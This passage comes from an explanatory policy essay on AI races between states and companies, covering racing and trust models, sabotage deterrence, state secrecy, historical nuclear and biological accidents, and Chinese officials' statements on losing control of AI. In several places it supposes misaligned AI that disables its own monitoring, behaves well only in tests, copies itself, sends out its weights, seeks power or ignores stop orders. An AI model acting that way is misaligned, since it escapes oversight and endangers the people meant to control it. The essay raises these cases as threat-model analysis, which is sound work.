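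Katzke and Futerman give an example that fits the threshold formula, in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome equally bad whether or not China keeps control. R therefore equals L, q is 0.2, and the highest acceptable risk is 20%. Because its 10% risk is below that limit, the United States goes ahead, even though it believes it is endangering humanity.

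They see a way out because neither state would want to build the system if it trusted the other not to. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same. Even inspections that are far from perfect could give it that much confidence.

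The confidence each state needs in the other depends heavily on what a lone racer expects to win. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would need more than 50% confidence in the other. If it were worth 11, a state would do better by racing no matter what the other did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which *Against racing to AGI* identifies as the view behind the case for racing. A leader who believes in the prize but thinks that losing control is nearly impossible would choose numbers like these. Katzke and Futerman show that these beliefs are inconsistent, since the sudden leap that makes the prize so large also makes control harder, but a government can still act on them for years.

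*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also treats domination by a rival and loss of control as separate outcomes, and argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. States would have to take loss of control seriously, but they wouldn't have to be altruistic.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to restrain one another by threats. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that the AI superpowers are already in this situation. They also recommend that states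 try to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armies.

A credible threat of sabotage makes moving first less attractive. It also makes waiting less frightening, because a state that holds back can still stop its rival. If the option of sabotage cut q from 0.4 to 0.2, the state that faces ruin if defeated would accept a 16% risk of losing control instead of 32%.

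For deterrence by threat of sabotage to work, each state has to know roughly how far the other has got. But a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide its project, and its rival might then strike too early or too late. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide so large a project. They see a danger that a rival may steal the work and keep up if its spies can get in, and may attack if they can't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. It also cites a response by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which sets out changes the sabotage proposal would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

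The political scientist James Fearon questions whether losing the race would be so terrible, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons, because the attacker could not rehearse under real conditions and the opponent could use decoys, move its missiles at random or disconnect its systems from networks. If Fearon is right, R is much smaller for a nuclear power than the advocates of racing assume, and it should behave more like the state that accepts only 8%.

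Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on their beliefs about a technology, which may be wrong. An air force chief convinced that an enemy could soon disarm his country might recommend an attack, even if Fearon could show the fear was baseless.

### What secrecy hides

Governments can classify their work and punish people who reveal it, and they are most likely to classify military projects. When a rival's capabilities are secret, planners have to guess, and they may assume the worst. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as their example. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had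 4, compared with their own 40.

Yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Most of the build-up therefore came after the mistake was known, so ignorance can explain why it started but not why it went so far. Secrecy can also prevent a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without provoking its rivals to do the same, while the Soviet Union's public launch of the Sputnik satellite led President Eisenhower to speed up the American programme.

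A state may also be unable to show that it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two companies whose competition raises the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. The risk comes from developing more advanced systems, so a company that stops can keep earning money from what it has already built. At first, each company wants to continue whatever the other does. As the danger grows, each comes to prefer stopping if the other stops too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by that point. If each learns this too slowly, there are stable outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

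Fudenberg and Koh say that their model may also apply to nations such as the United States and China. Suppose a defence ministry halts a classified training run in March and its rival can't confirm this until September. The ministry would lose ground for six months and get nothing in return, and officials who foresaw this might be less willing to halt. In the model, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each side thinks it too likely that the other will never stop under any circumstances. But faster detection can also tempt each side to wait for the other to stop first, and at moderate levels of trust this can destroy an agreement that would otherwise have held.

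Governments may also hide accidents. Engineers on a classified project might find that a common training method sometimes produces models that switch off their own monitoring. If they could publish this, every laboratory that used the method could check its models. Otherwise, the next project has to discover the fault for itself, perhaps in a system that an army already relies on. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each state then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. In such a race, even bitter rivals would benefit from telling each other about faults.

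A classified project also has fewer people checking it. Katzke and Futerman expect a project built for a race to move quickly, in secret and without public input, and they think extreme security could put off talented researchers. A government could still give independent inspectors security clearance and the power to halt the work. But if a manager overruled these inspectors, they couldn't turn to the journalists and courts that scrutinise companies. They could only appeal within the organisation that wanted the system finished.

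Openness also carries a risk, because an inspector who confirms that a state has stopped one project may learn about its other weapons. Katzke and Futerman take this problem from research on why arms control is rare. They accept that it rules out treaties on military AI in general, but they think superintelligence would be easier to police because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. However, satellite photographs would not easily show whether the computers inside were training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. Katzke and Futerman rely partly on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who are more pessimistic in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in an arms control "dead zone", because its military and civilian uses are often identical and inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. They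 propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware or watermarks.

### Companies race too

Most of this applies to companies too. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes in the same collection that competition is already causing companies to cut corners on safety and security. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

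Companies have one advantage over governments, which is that a government can end a race among them by law. If two American companies both want to slow down but don't trust each other, Congress can require both to do so and punish the one that cheats. No authority stands above the United States and China, so a race among governments has to end by agreement or by threats.

Governments may also overestimate q. A company can try a competitor's product on the day it goes on sale, whereas a defence ministry may depend on intelligence reports about a programme it has never seen. Officials who believe, in the Pentagon's phrase, that "speed wins" are likely to read those reports pessimistically. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that this long uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race could be more stable. Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous. His argument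 seems stronger for loss of control, since knowing more about a rival's system would not give engineers more time to test their own.

### One national project or several companies

Some people hope that a government would end the race among its own companies by merging them into a single project. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, because fewer teams usually means less danger in their model. But the benefit shrinks if the merger makes the remaining rivals more hostile. In the example above, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 were exactly as dangerous as two states with an enmity of 1. If the foreign state was already racing, merging the five companies would still remove four competitors.

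A single project would also let a government decide when to stop. If five companies disagree slightly about the danger, the boldest one sets the pace and the others may feel they have to follow. One director could halt all the work at once, but could also ignore a warning that one of five competing companies would have acted on. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme centralisation would make the project more vulnerable to a single attack and give its leaders dangerous power in their own country.

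Such a project could protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A rival that stole them could close the gap with little effort, and it might use the model without the precautions its builders had developed. Good security therefore lowers q and gives the leader time to be careful. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states also choose more safety when they know they are highly capable but can't see their rivals. Katzke and Futerman reply that security is never perfect and that the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Still, a government can guard the weights without hiding accidents, safety test results or the fact that it has stopped a project.

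### Who wants a weapon that disobeys?

Rivalry could make governments more careful. An army gains little from a weapon that might ignore its orders, so a state that wants to win has a military reason to prevent misalignment. In the threshold formula, all three illustrative actors would refuse a system when p is 35%, but all three would use it if research lowered p to 5%. The race models leave out this effect because they subtract safety from capability by definition. The fastest project might be among the safest if better control also makes a system more useful.

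This reasoning works well for obvious faults, since a ministry will refuse to pay for a model that misdirects one drone in ten. It works less well for a model that obeys in every exercise and would disobey only if it could permanently disable its operators' controls. To look for that fault, a general who believes the enemy is six months behind would have to delay a system that has passed every test.

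## Have governments run hazardous technology more safely than companies?

Governments have run reactors, germ laboratories and nuclear arsenals for decades, and their record gives some idea of how they might handle AI. The fairest evidence comes from industries in which governments and companies run the same kind of plant, because researchers can compare owners while the technology stays the same. The dangers in those industries are much smaller than those of a runaway AI system.

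### Same plant, different owner

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) found that public owners did worse than private owners on all four measures of compliance with two American environmental laws, after adjusting for differences such as local poverty, past violations and the source of the water. For the Clean Air Act, the study covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it covered 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, of which governments owned 89%.

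| Violation | Extra violations under public ownership | Increase relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act in a year | 1 percentage point | 9% |
| Serious breach of the Clean Air Act in a year | 1 percentage point | 20% |
| Unsafe or badly treated water, breaches per utility per year | 0.02 | 14% |
| Failure to test water or report results, breaches per utility per year | 0.18 | 29% |

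The last row is the most relevant to loss of control because a skipped test is usually the fault of a utility's managers, while unsafe water may be the result of a dirty river. A utility that tests less also finds fewer problems, so the figures for unsafe water may make publicly owned utilities look safer than they are.

Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap by the different incentives that managers face. A private utility can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to raise charges. Public bodies also risk less by breaking the law. Regulators were about 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital than a private one for violating the Clean Air Act, although differences in other penalties were not statistically significant. A regulator can threaten to close a company but can't credibly threaten to close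 a public body such as the US Navy. Public bodies may also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court cases over the environmental damage from its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption through legislation.

A defence ministry that broke its own government's AI rules would have similar advantages. But Konisky and Teodoro mostly studied town waterworks, and only 73 of the utilities were federal. When they widened the air pollution sample to many other industries, the difference between public and private owners was no longer significant. An earlier study of drinking water, by Wallsten and Kosec, concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro think its figures agree with theirs.

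### Profit and the reactor

American nuclear power seems to offer a higher-stakes comparison. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that had to compete on price. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at the unsold ones over the same period. For example, if emergency shutdowns had fallen by two a year at the sold reactors and by one at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be a reduction of one a year.

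Hausman found that safety improved after the reactors were sold. Fires, unplanned power changes, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell, although such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Output also rose by about 10 percentage points. She suggests that the new owners took more care because they lost large profits whenever a reactor was shut down. The old owners could recover their costs through regulated prices, so they had less to lose.

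Researchers dispute the size of the improvement. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was not statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even Lei and Tsai's figures show no sign that profit-seeking owners had more emergency shutdowns.

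The sellers were mostly companies too. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) describes them as "regulated, investor-owned utilities". The sales are therefore evidence of how competition affects private owners, but provide very little evidence of how companies compare with governments.

Hausman also stresses that the result depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe. An owner whose plant was about to close might skip repairs, as a failing AI start-up might skip tests. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, looked at deregulation in American aviation and railways and in British nuclear power. It concluded that competition could be compatible with a reasonable safety record, but found some harm in all three industries, some of it from staff cuts and heavier use of contractors.

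Outside scrutiny may matter more than who owns the plant. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors whose operating licences took longer to review went on to have fewer reportable safety events. The correlation held up under many statistical controls, but the longer reviews may not be what made those reactors safer.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons offer the best support for the idea that states put control first. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. Engineers can't fully satisfy both requirements, because every extra lock that makes an unauthorised explosion less likely also gives the weapon another way to fail when its use is authorised.

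By the early 1960s the United States had spread nuclear weapons among its NATO allies, often with weak safeguards. After reading a congressional report on the problem, President Kennedy halted the dispersal, and the Sandia laboratory rushed to develop coded locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they considered readiness more important. Supporters of the locks changed their name from "prescribed action links" to "permissive action links" to make them sound less restrictive to the military.

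So a government accepted limits on its most powerful weapons during an arms race, over its generals' objections. But it had built and deployed those weapons for more than fifteen years before it started fitting the locks. A government that treated AI the same way might add strong controls only after its army had come to depend on it.

The locks also have limits. A Department of Defense manual describes them as delaying deliberate unauthorised use while making authorised use easier. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that no command system can combine tight control with the flexibility that war requires, and that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike. The locks also need only restrain people, since a bomb cannot try to unlock itself, whereas a misaligned AI system might look for a way around its restrictions.

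### Near-accidents in the American arsenal

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined how well the US military had kept the "never" half of the rule. He compared two theories. According to the first, a well-run organisation can handle hazardous technology almost without accidents if it has backups, trains its staff and learns from mistakes. According to the second, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another will sooner or later fail in ways that nobody foresaw. Sagan concluded that the second theory better explained the record of American nuclear forces. They had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war, which seemed to support the first theory, but he found a long series of near-accidents.

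On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault instead set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they assumed war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

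Safeguards sometimes created danger themselves. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It was monitoring an early-warning radar station there so that, if the station went silent, commanders could tell whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a communications link had failed. The bombs' conventional explosives went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion. Commanders might have mistaken a nuclear explosion for the attack that the bomber was supposed to help them detect.

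Sagan also argued that secrecy, and officers' wish to avoid blame, made it harder for the military to learn from such events. The Republic of Agora (2025), in a study of how successive presidents dealt with nuclear weapons, lists mishaps that undermined command and control among its main themes. It is hard to say how much of the good final record was due to skill and how much to luck. The Volk Field incident could support either explanation, because the officer caught the machine's mistake in time, but the fighters might have taken off if he had been a minute slower.

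### The missing filter at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. Officials blamed diseased meat or natural causes for ten years, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), a study by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues, mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from a military microbiology facility, and livestock had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, so the researchers concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility into the air.

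At least 66 people died, according to UTMB, a medical university in Texas. A maintenance worker had removed an air filter, and nobody replaced it before production resumed. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers soon noticed the mistake. By his own estimate, a wind blowing towards the city could have raised the death toll to hundreds of thousands.

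A missing filter could cause an accident at a private vaccine factory too, but a company would find it harder to hide the cause for ten years. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so an honest explanation would have exposed a secret, illegal programme. The government also controlled the police, hospitals and press.

Officials may hide accidents from an autocrat, but that doesn't seem to have been the main problem here. The National Security Archive describes American intelligence about roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the facility, and about a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister that spring. If the visit was connected with the leak, Moscow knew about it early and still hid the cause from its own citizens. An autocrat could therefore be well informed about an AI accident and do everything he could to contain it, while leaving other users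 of the same system in danger.

### What Chernobyl's operators didn't know

The Soviet state had several warnings about the RBMK reactor before one exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986. In May 1983 the KGB officer Samoylov (1983) reported, in a passage that someone underlined, that Chernobyl was among the country's three most dangerous nuclear stations, partly because engineers could hardly add a protective shell to the design.

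Another fault was in the control rods, which operators push into a reactor to slow the reaction. Under some conditions, inserting the rods into an RBMK briefly sped it up instead. According to *Reasons and scale of the accident*, a history published by the Chornobyl plant, engineers documented this in December 1983 during tests at two reactors, including the one that later exploded. The institutes responsible for the design considered the problem, but the planned improvements to RBMKs came slowly or not at all.

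Soviet secrecy also kept safety information from the people running the reactors. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, quoting a book on the subject, counts at least thirteen serious reactor accidents before Chernobyl and says the authorities concealed them even from the industry's own managers and operators. After a partial meltdown at Leningrad in 1975, new regulations required operators to shut down a reactor if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the core. An operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International claims that staff thought the rule was meant to spread power evenly through the core. Their manuals did not warn that with so few rods in place, the emergency shutdown system could have the opposite of its intended effect. The operators had an interest in blaming the designers, but the plant's own history also says the fault was known.

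According to another article in Nuclear Engineering International, at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986 the Soviet delegation mostly blamed the operators, and international experts at first accepted this. In a later report, the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, pointed to a lack of feedback from operating experience and to poor communication between designers, operators and regulators.

State ownership can't be the whole explanation, because Britain rejected this kind of reactor when its nuclear power stations also belonged to the state. A British assessment in 1977 found the RBMK design unacceptable, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), and Britain later decided against building similar reactors, partly because a safe enough version would have cost too much. Soviet planners chose the RBMK partly because it avoided weaknesses in their heavy industry.

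### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows that even a secret project in a race may investigate a risk to the whole world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen in the air and that the reaction might spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, whose account appears in HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), Compton said that all work should stop if there was even the slightest chance of this.

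Hans Bethe, the head of the project's theoretical division, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. He later said, "I didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Before the first test, in July 1945, the physicists were satisfied that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Even so, James Conant, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking for a moment, when he saw the enormous flash, that the atmosphere had caught fire.

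Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the full argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. A fusion reaction can only spread if it produces energy faster than the hot gas loses it. They made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the losses were always greater than the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". But at extreme temperatures, far beyond what their bombs could reach, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, which they called disquieting. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

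The check was serious, but the people who made it were also building the bomb. Bethe (1946) wrote in the March issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the public's concern was justified and needed detailed examination. Outside physicists could do their own calculations, but they could not examine the laboratory's report until it was declassified in 1973.

The check also took only some of the physicists' time and did not stop the project. Because they found the danger negligible, Compton never had to choose between the bomb and the safety of the world. If they had put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand, while believing that Germany might build a bomb first, his reported promise would have been much harder to keep.

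### From reactors to AI

None of these technologies had goals of its own, whereas a misaligned AI system might behave well only during tests. The filter at Sverdlovsk would have been missing during an inspection too, and the Chernobyl control rods behaved no better when engineers tested them. The Los Alamos physicists could also rely on well-established laws about how hot gas loses energy. Engineers have no comparable theory for calculating what a trained model will do, so equally honest AI researchers would have much more trouble ruling out a catastrophe.

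The history of how people handled faults is easier to apply to AI. Operators of a military model would need to know why a safety rule exists, or they might break it in an emergency as the staff at Chernobyl did.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. People remember Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl because they went wrong, and both happened in the Soviet Union. Choosing Bhopal and Fukushima instead could make companies look reckless. Gas from a pesticide plant run by an American company's Indian subsidiary killed thousands of people at Bhopal in 1984, and a private utility ran the reactors at Fukushima. The studies by Konisky and Teodoro and by Hausman avoid this problem because they include plants where nothing went wrong, but the harms they measure are mostly small and frequent. An owner's careful handling of small leaks may be a poor guide to how it would handle a danger that has never occurred.

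Companies also have almost no record to compare with that of the nuclear arsenals, because they have rarely run their own weapons programmes. American companies built and operated factories for the nuclear weapons programme, but the government paid them, set their production targets and kept their work secret. An AI company with a classified defence contract would be in much the same position, and might have both a company's need to please its customer and a state's ability to hide accidents.

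## What have China's leaders said about losing control of AI?

Chinese officials have spoken directly about losing control of AI. In 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to stop an AI system. A year later, experts working under the internet regulator described a future AI that copies itself and seeks power. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, who heads the party and the state, publicly called for measures against loss of control. Two months later, his security minister listed six risks from AI, and AI escaping human control was not among them. These speakers differ in rank and use "control" in several senses.

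### Wild horses and Pandora's box

In May 2023 Xi chaired a party meeting that called for safeguarding political security and improving the security governance of AI and internet data, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023). "Political security" is the official term for protecting the party's rule and the political system.

That July, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, compared AI to a wild horse that might run away. He told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", by which he clearly meant human control over AI systems. He also wanted states to ensure that machines do not kill autonomously. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) collection of Chinese statements, quotes the speech.

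In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. This promise is narrow but specific. Connecting an AI system to the launch controls would plainly break it, whereas it would be hard to say what breaks a promise to keep AI "safe".

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. In the passages that MIRI quotes, he called the result of "reckless competition among countries" a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious and serious threat that people ignore. He hoped that rules made through the UN would make AI an Ali Baba's treasure cave rather than a Pandora's box. The second image could refer to losing control of AI, since Pandora could not put back what she had let out, but it could equally refer to an arms race or a flood of faked videos. Six months later, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for governing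 AI "as soon as possible", but the sentence MIRI quotes from him doesn't name any danger.

### What the technical frameworks describe

Technical experts wrote the most detailed official Chinese descriptions of AI escaping human control. In September 2024, they published the first AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, calls this China's first explicit scenario of future loss of control.

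Western safety researchers describe the same danger, but most of them would leave out self-awareness. A system could copy itself to other servers simply because it had learned in training that more copies finish more tasks.

Version 2.0, from September 2025, described a more abrupt scenario, in which AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. A leap is dangerous because engineers may have tested their controls on a much weaker system. The new version also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A later expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, including the possibility of "AI breaking loose".

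The same document also uses "loss of control" to describe misuse, a different problem in which the AI obeys its user. Sheehan and Singer quote a warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The fear is that terrorists could learn from a chatbot how to make a weapon, and the proposed remedy is to remove sensitive material from the training data.

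An appendix calls for human control at critical stages, so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". A hospital would meet this requirement if a doctor signed every prescription its AI system drafted, but it still might not be able to shut the system down if the system started copying itself. The framework's circuit breakers and "one-click control" address that risk more directly. In the framework's own scenario, though, a switch in one data centre might come too late, because the AI would already have copies running elsewhere.

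Two bodies under the regulator, one responsible for technical standards and the other for computer emergencies, released version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer found that the contributors included leading universities and research laboratories, as well as the technology companies Alibaba and Huawei. It is therefore hard to tell how much the text reflects the state's fears rather than those of the engineers it consulted. The text covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer leave open how the party ranks them, but expect political content to remain its top concern.

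### Xi in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech titled *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026), or "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance". In the second of his four points, which was about risk, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end of the official English version, he also wants to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence ties this more closely to speed, and means roughly that the faster AI develops, the more promptly such measures must improve.

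He did not suggest slowing down. Like Zhang, he compared AI to a horse, but he called it a "fine steed" that should gallop with both speed and stability.

MIRI quotes Xi's words about human control but leaves out his next sentence, in which he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Fortune (2026) notes in its report on the speech that American-led restrictions have kept some of the most advanced technology from China. Xi therefore asked people to keep control of AI and, in the same paragraph, asked the United States, without naming it, to loosen its controls on technology.

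His first point, encouraging open source, is also hard to reconcile with the second. Many Chinese AI companies practise open source by publishing their models' weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company cannot recall them, and an emergency order from Beijing would not reach copies abroad. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' responses to the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China observes that the risks of release grow as open models become more powerful, but that Xi isn't ready to abandon them.

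In the same collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. "Loss of control" (失控) is less ambiguous than the older official word "controllable" (可控), and Arcesati thinks Xi probably meant AI systems going wrong. She also notes that he separated "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones. An inherent risk would come from the system itself, such as a model that ignores an order to stop, and a secondary one from its effects on society, such as unemployment. The distinction could mean that Xi worries about unpredictable behaviour, though she finds no clear sign that China's leaders share international researchers' concern about misalignment.

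She also mentions an essay that the party's top theory journal published the day before. If it reflects official thinking, the party is moving towards a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving people's own judgement and power. For example, a judge who approves every sentence that an AI system drafts without reading any of them could still switch the system off at any moment, so she hasn't lost control of it in the sense that safety researchers use. She probably has lost control by the essay's standard, because she is no longer using her own judgement.

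### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's main civilian intelligence service. On 13 September 2026 he published a long article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the country's internet regulator manages. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site, reproduces much of his list of risks.

Chen began with political security. By June 2026 more than 500 million people in China were using AI products, and he warned that "hostile forces" could use fake videos, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply. The second risk was cyberattack, and he cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attack and defence were becoming fully automatic. The third was espionage and leaks, and the fourth was leading countries using export controls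 and closed technology to hold others back. The fifth was the strain on social governance from opaque algorithms, poisoned data, and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. The last was the change in warfare, where he thought whoever had the better algorithms would hold the initiative.

In five of the six risks, the danger comes mainly from hostile people or rival states, and the AI does what they want. Even when Chen discussed AI agents, he worried about outsiders remotely taking over the permissions that users had granted the agents. The fifth risk comes closest to loss of control, since an official may be unable to correct a system whose reasoning he can't follow. But Chen's complaint was that laws and ethics lag behind the technology.

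His remedies have the same focus. Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* lists the party's overall leadership, better monitoring and warning, a platform for supervising AI safety, and more research into chips and basic software. Domestic chips would make China more independent of the United States, but they would not make a model running on them easier to control. The monitoring could help more. A platform designed to detect foreign intruders might also detect an AI agent sending its own weights to a server abroad, because the network traffic would look much the same.

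*China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard, calls Chen's article one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI. It finds that Chen sees those dangers mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026), a French commentary on Chen's article, concludes that the party worries most about keeping political control.

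Chen's job partly explains this, since a minister who hunts spies will naturally write about spies. The absence of runaway AI from his list is therefore only weak evidence that other Chinese leaders dismiss the risk. It is better evidence about his own ministry, which would presumably have much to do in an emergency and seems to be preparing for a human enemy.

### Who has to listen?

An ambassador presents his government's position to foreigners and cannot give orders to an AI company at home. A technical framework has more influence on companies, but they can legally ignore it. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 of China's framework with the voluntary AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, though they expect China to turn version 2.0 into binding standards much faster. Within four months of version 1.0, the standards body had drafted a plan for the technical standards needed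 to carry it out.

Xi's statements carry the most authority because other officials build on them. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reproduces the opening of an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who quotes Xi's instructions on AI in the first paragraph. Chen then asks readers to study Xi's statements under eight headings, according to the translation in Cowhig (2026), *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. An official applying for money to research loss of control can now quote Xi, which he couldn't do a year earlier.

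| Date | Speaker or text | Standing | What people are to control, or fear losing control of |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun | Government position presented abroad | AI systems, which people must be able to stop |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Voluntary technical guidance | AI that copies itself and seeks power |
| November 2024 | Xi, with Biden | Political promise between leaders | Nuclear weapons |
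| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang | Speech by a senior leader | Competition among countries |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Voluntary technical guidance | AI that breaks loose, and also knowledge of weapons |
| July 2026 | Theory journal essay | Party thinking, with no legal force | People's own judgement and power |
| July 2026 | Xi in Shanghai | Highest political authority, with no specific duties | AI systems |
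| September 2026 | Chen Yixin | Guidance from one ministry | Society, information and technology, against foreign enemies |

The texts with the most authority have the least detail. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds that its new model ignored a stop order in three out of 1,000 tests, and its director must decide whether to release it. Xi said in his speech that AI must stay under human control, but not whether three failures are too many. The framework describes the kind of behaviour the director should worry about, but leaves the decision to her. The May 2026 guidelines for AI agents mention "operational loss of control" among other security risks.

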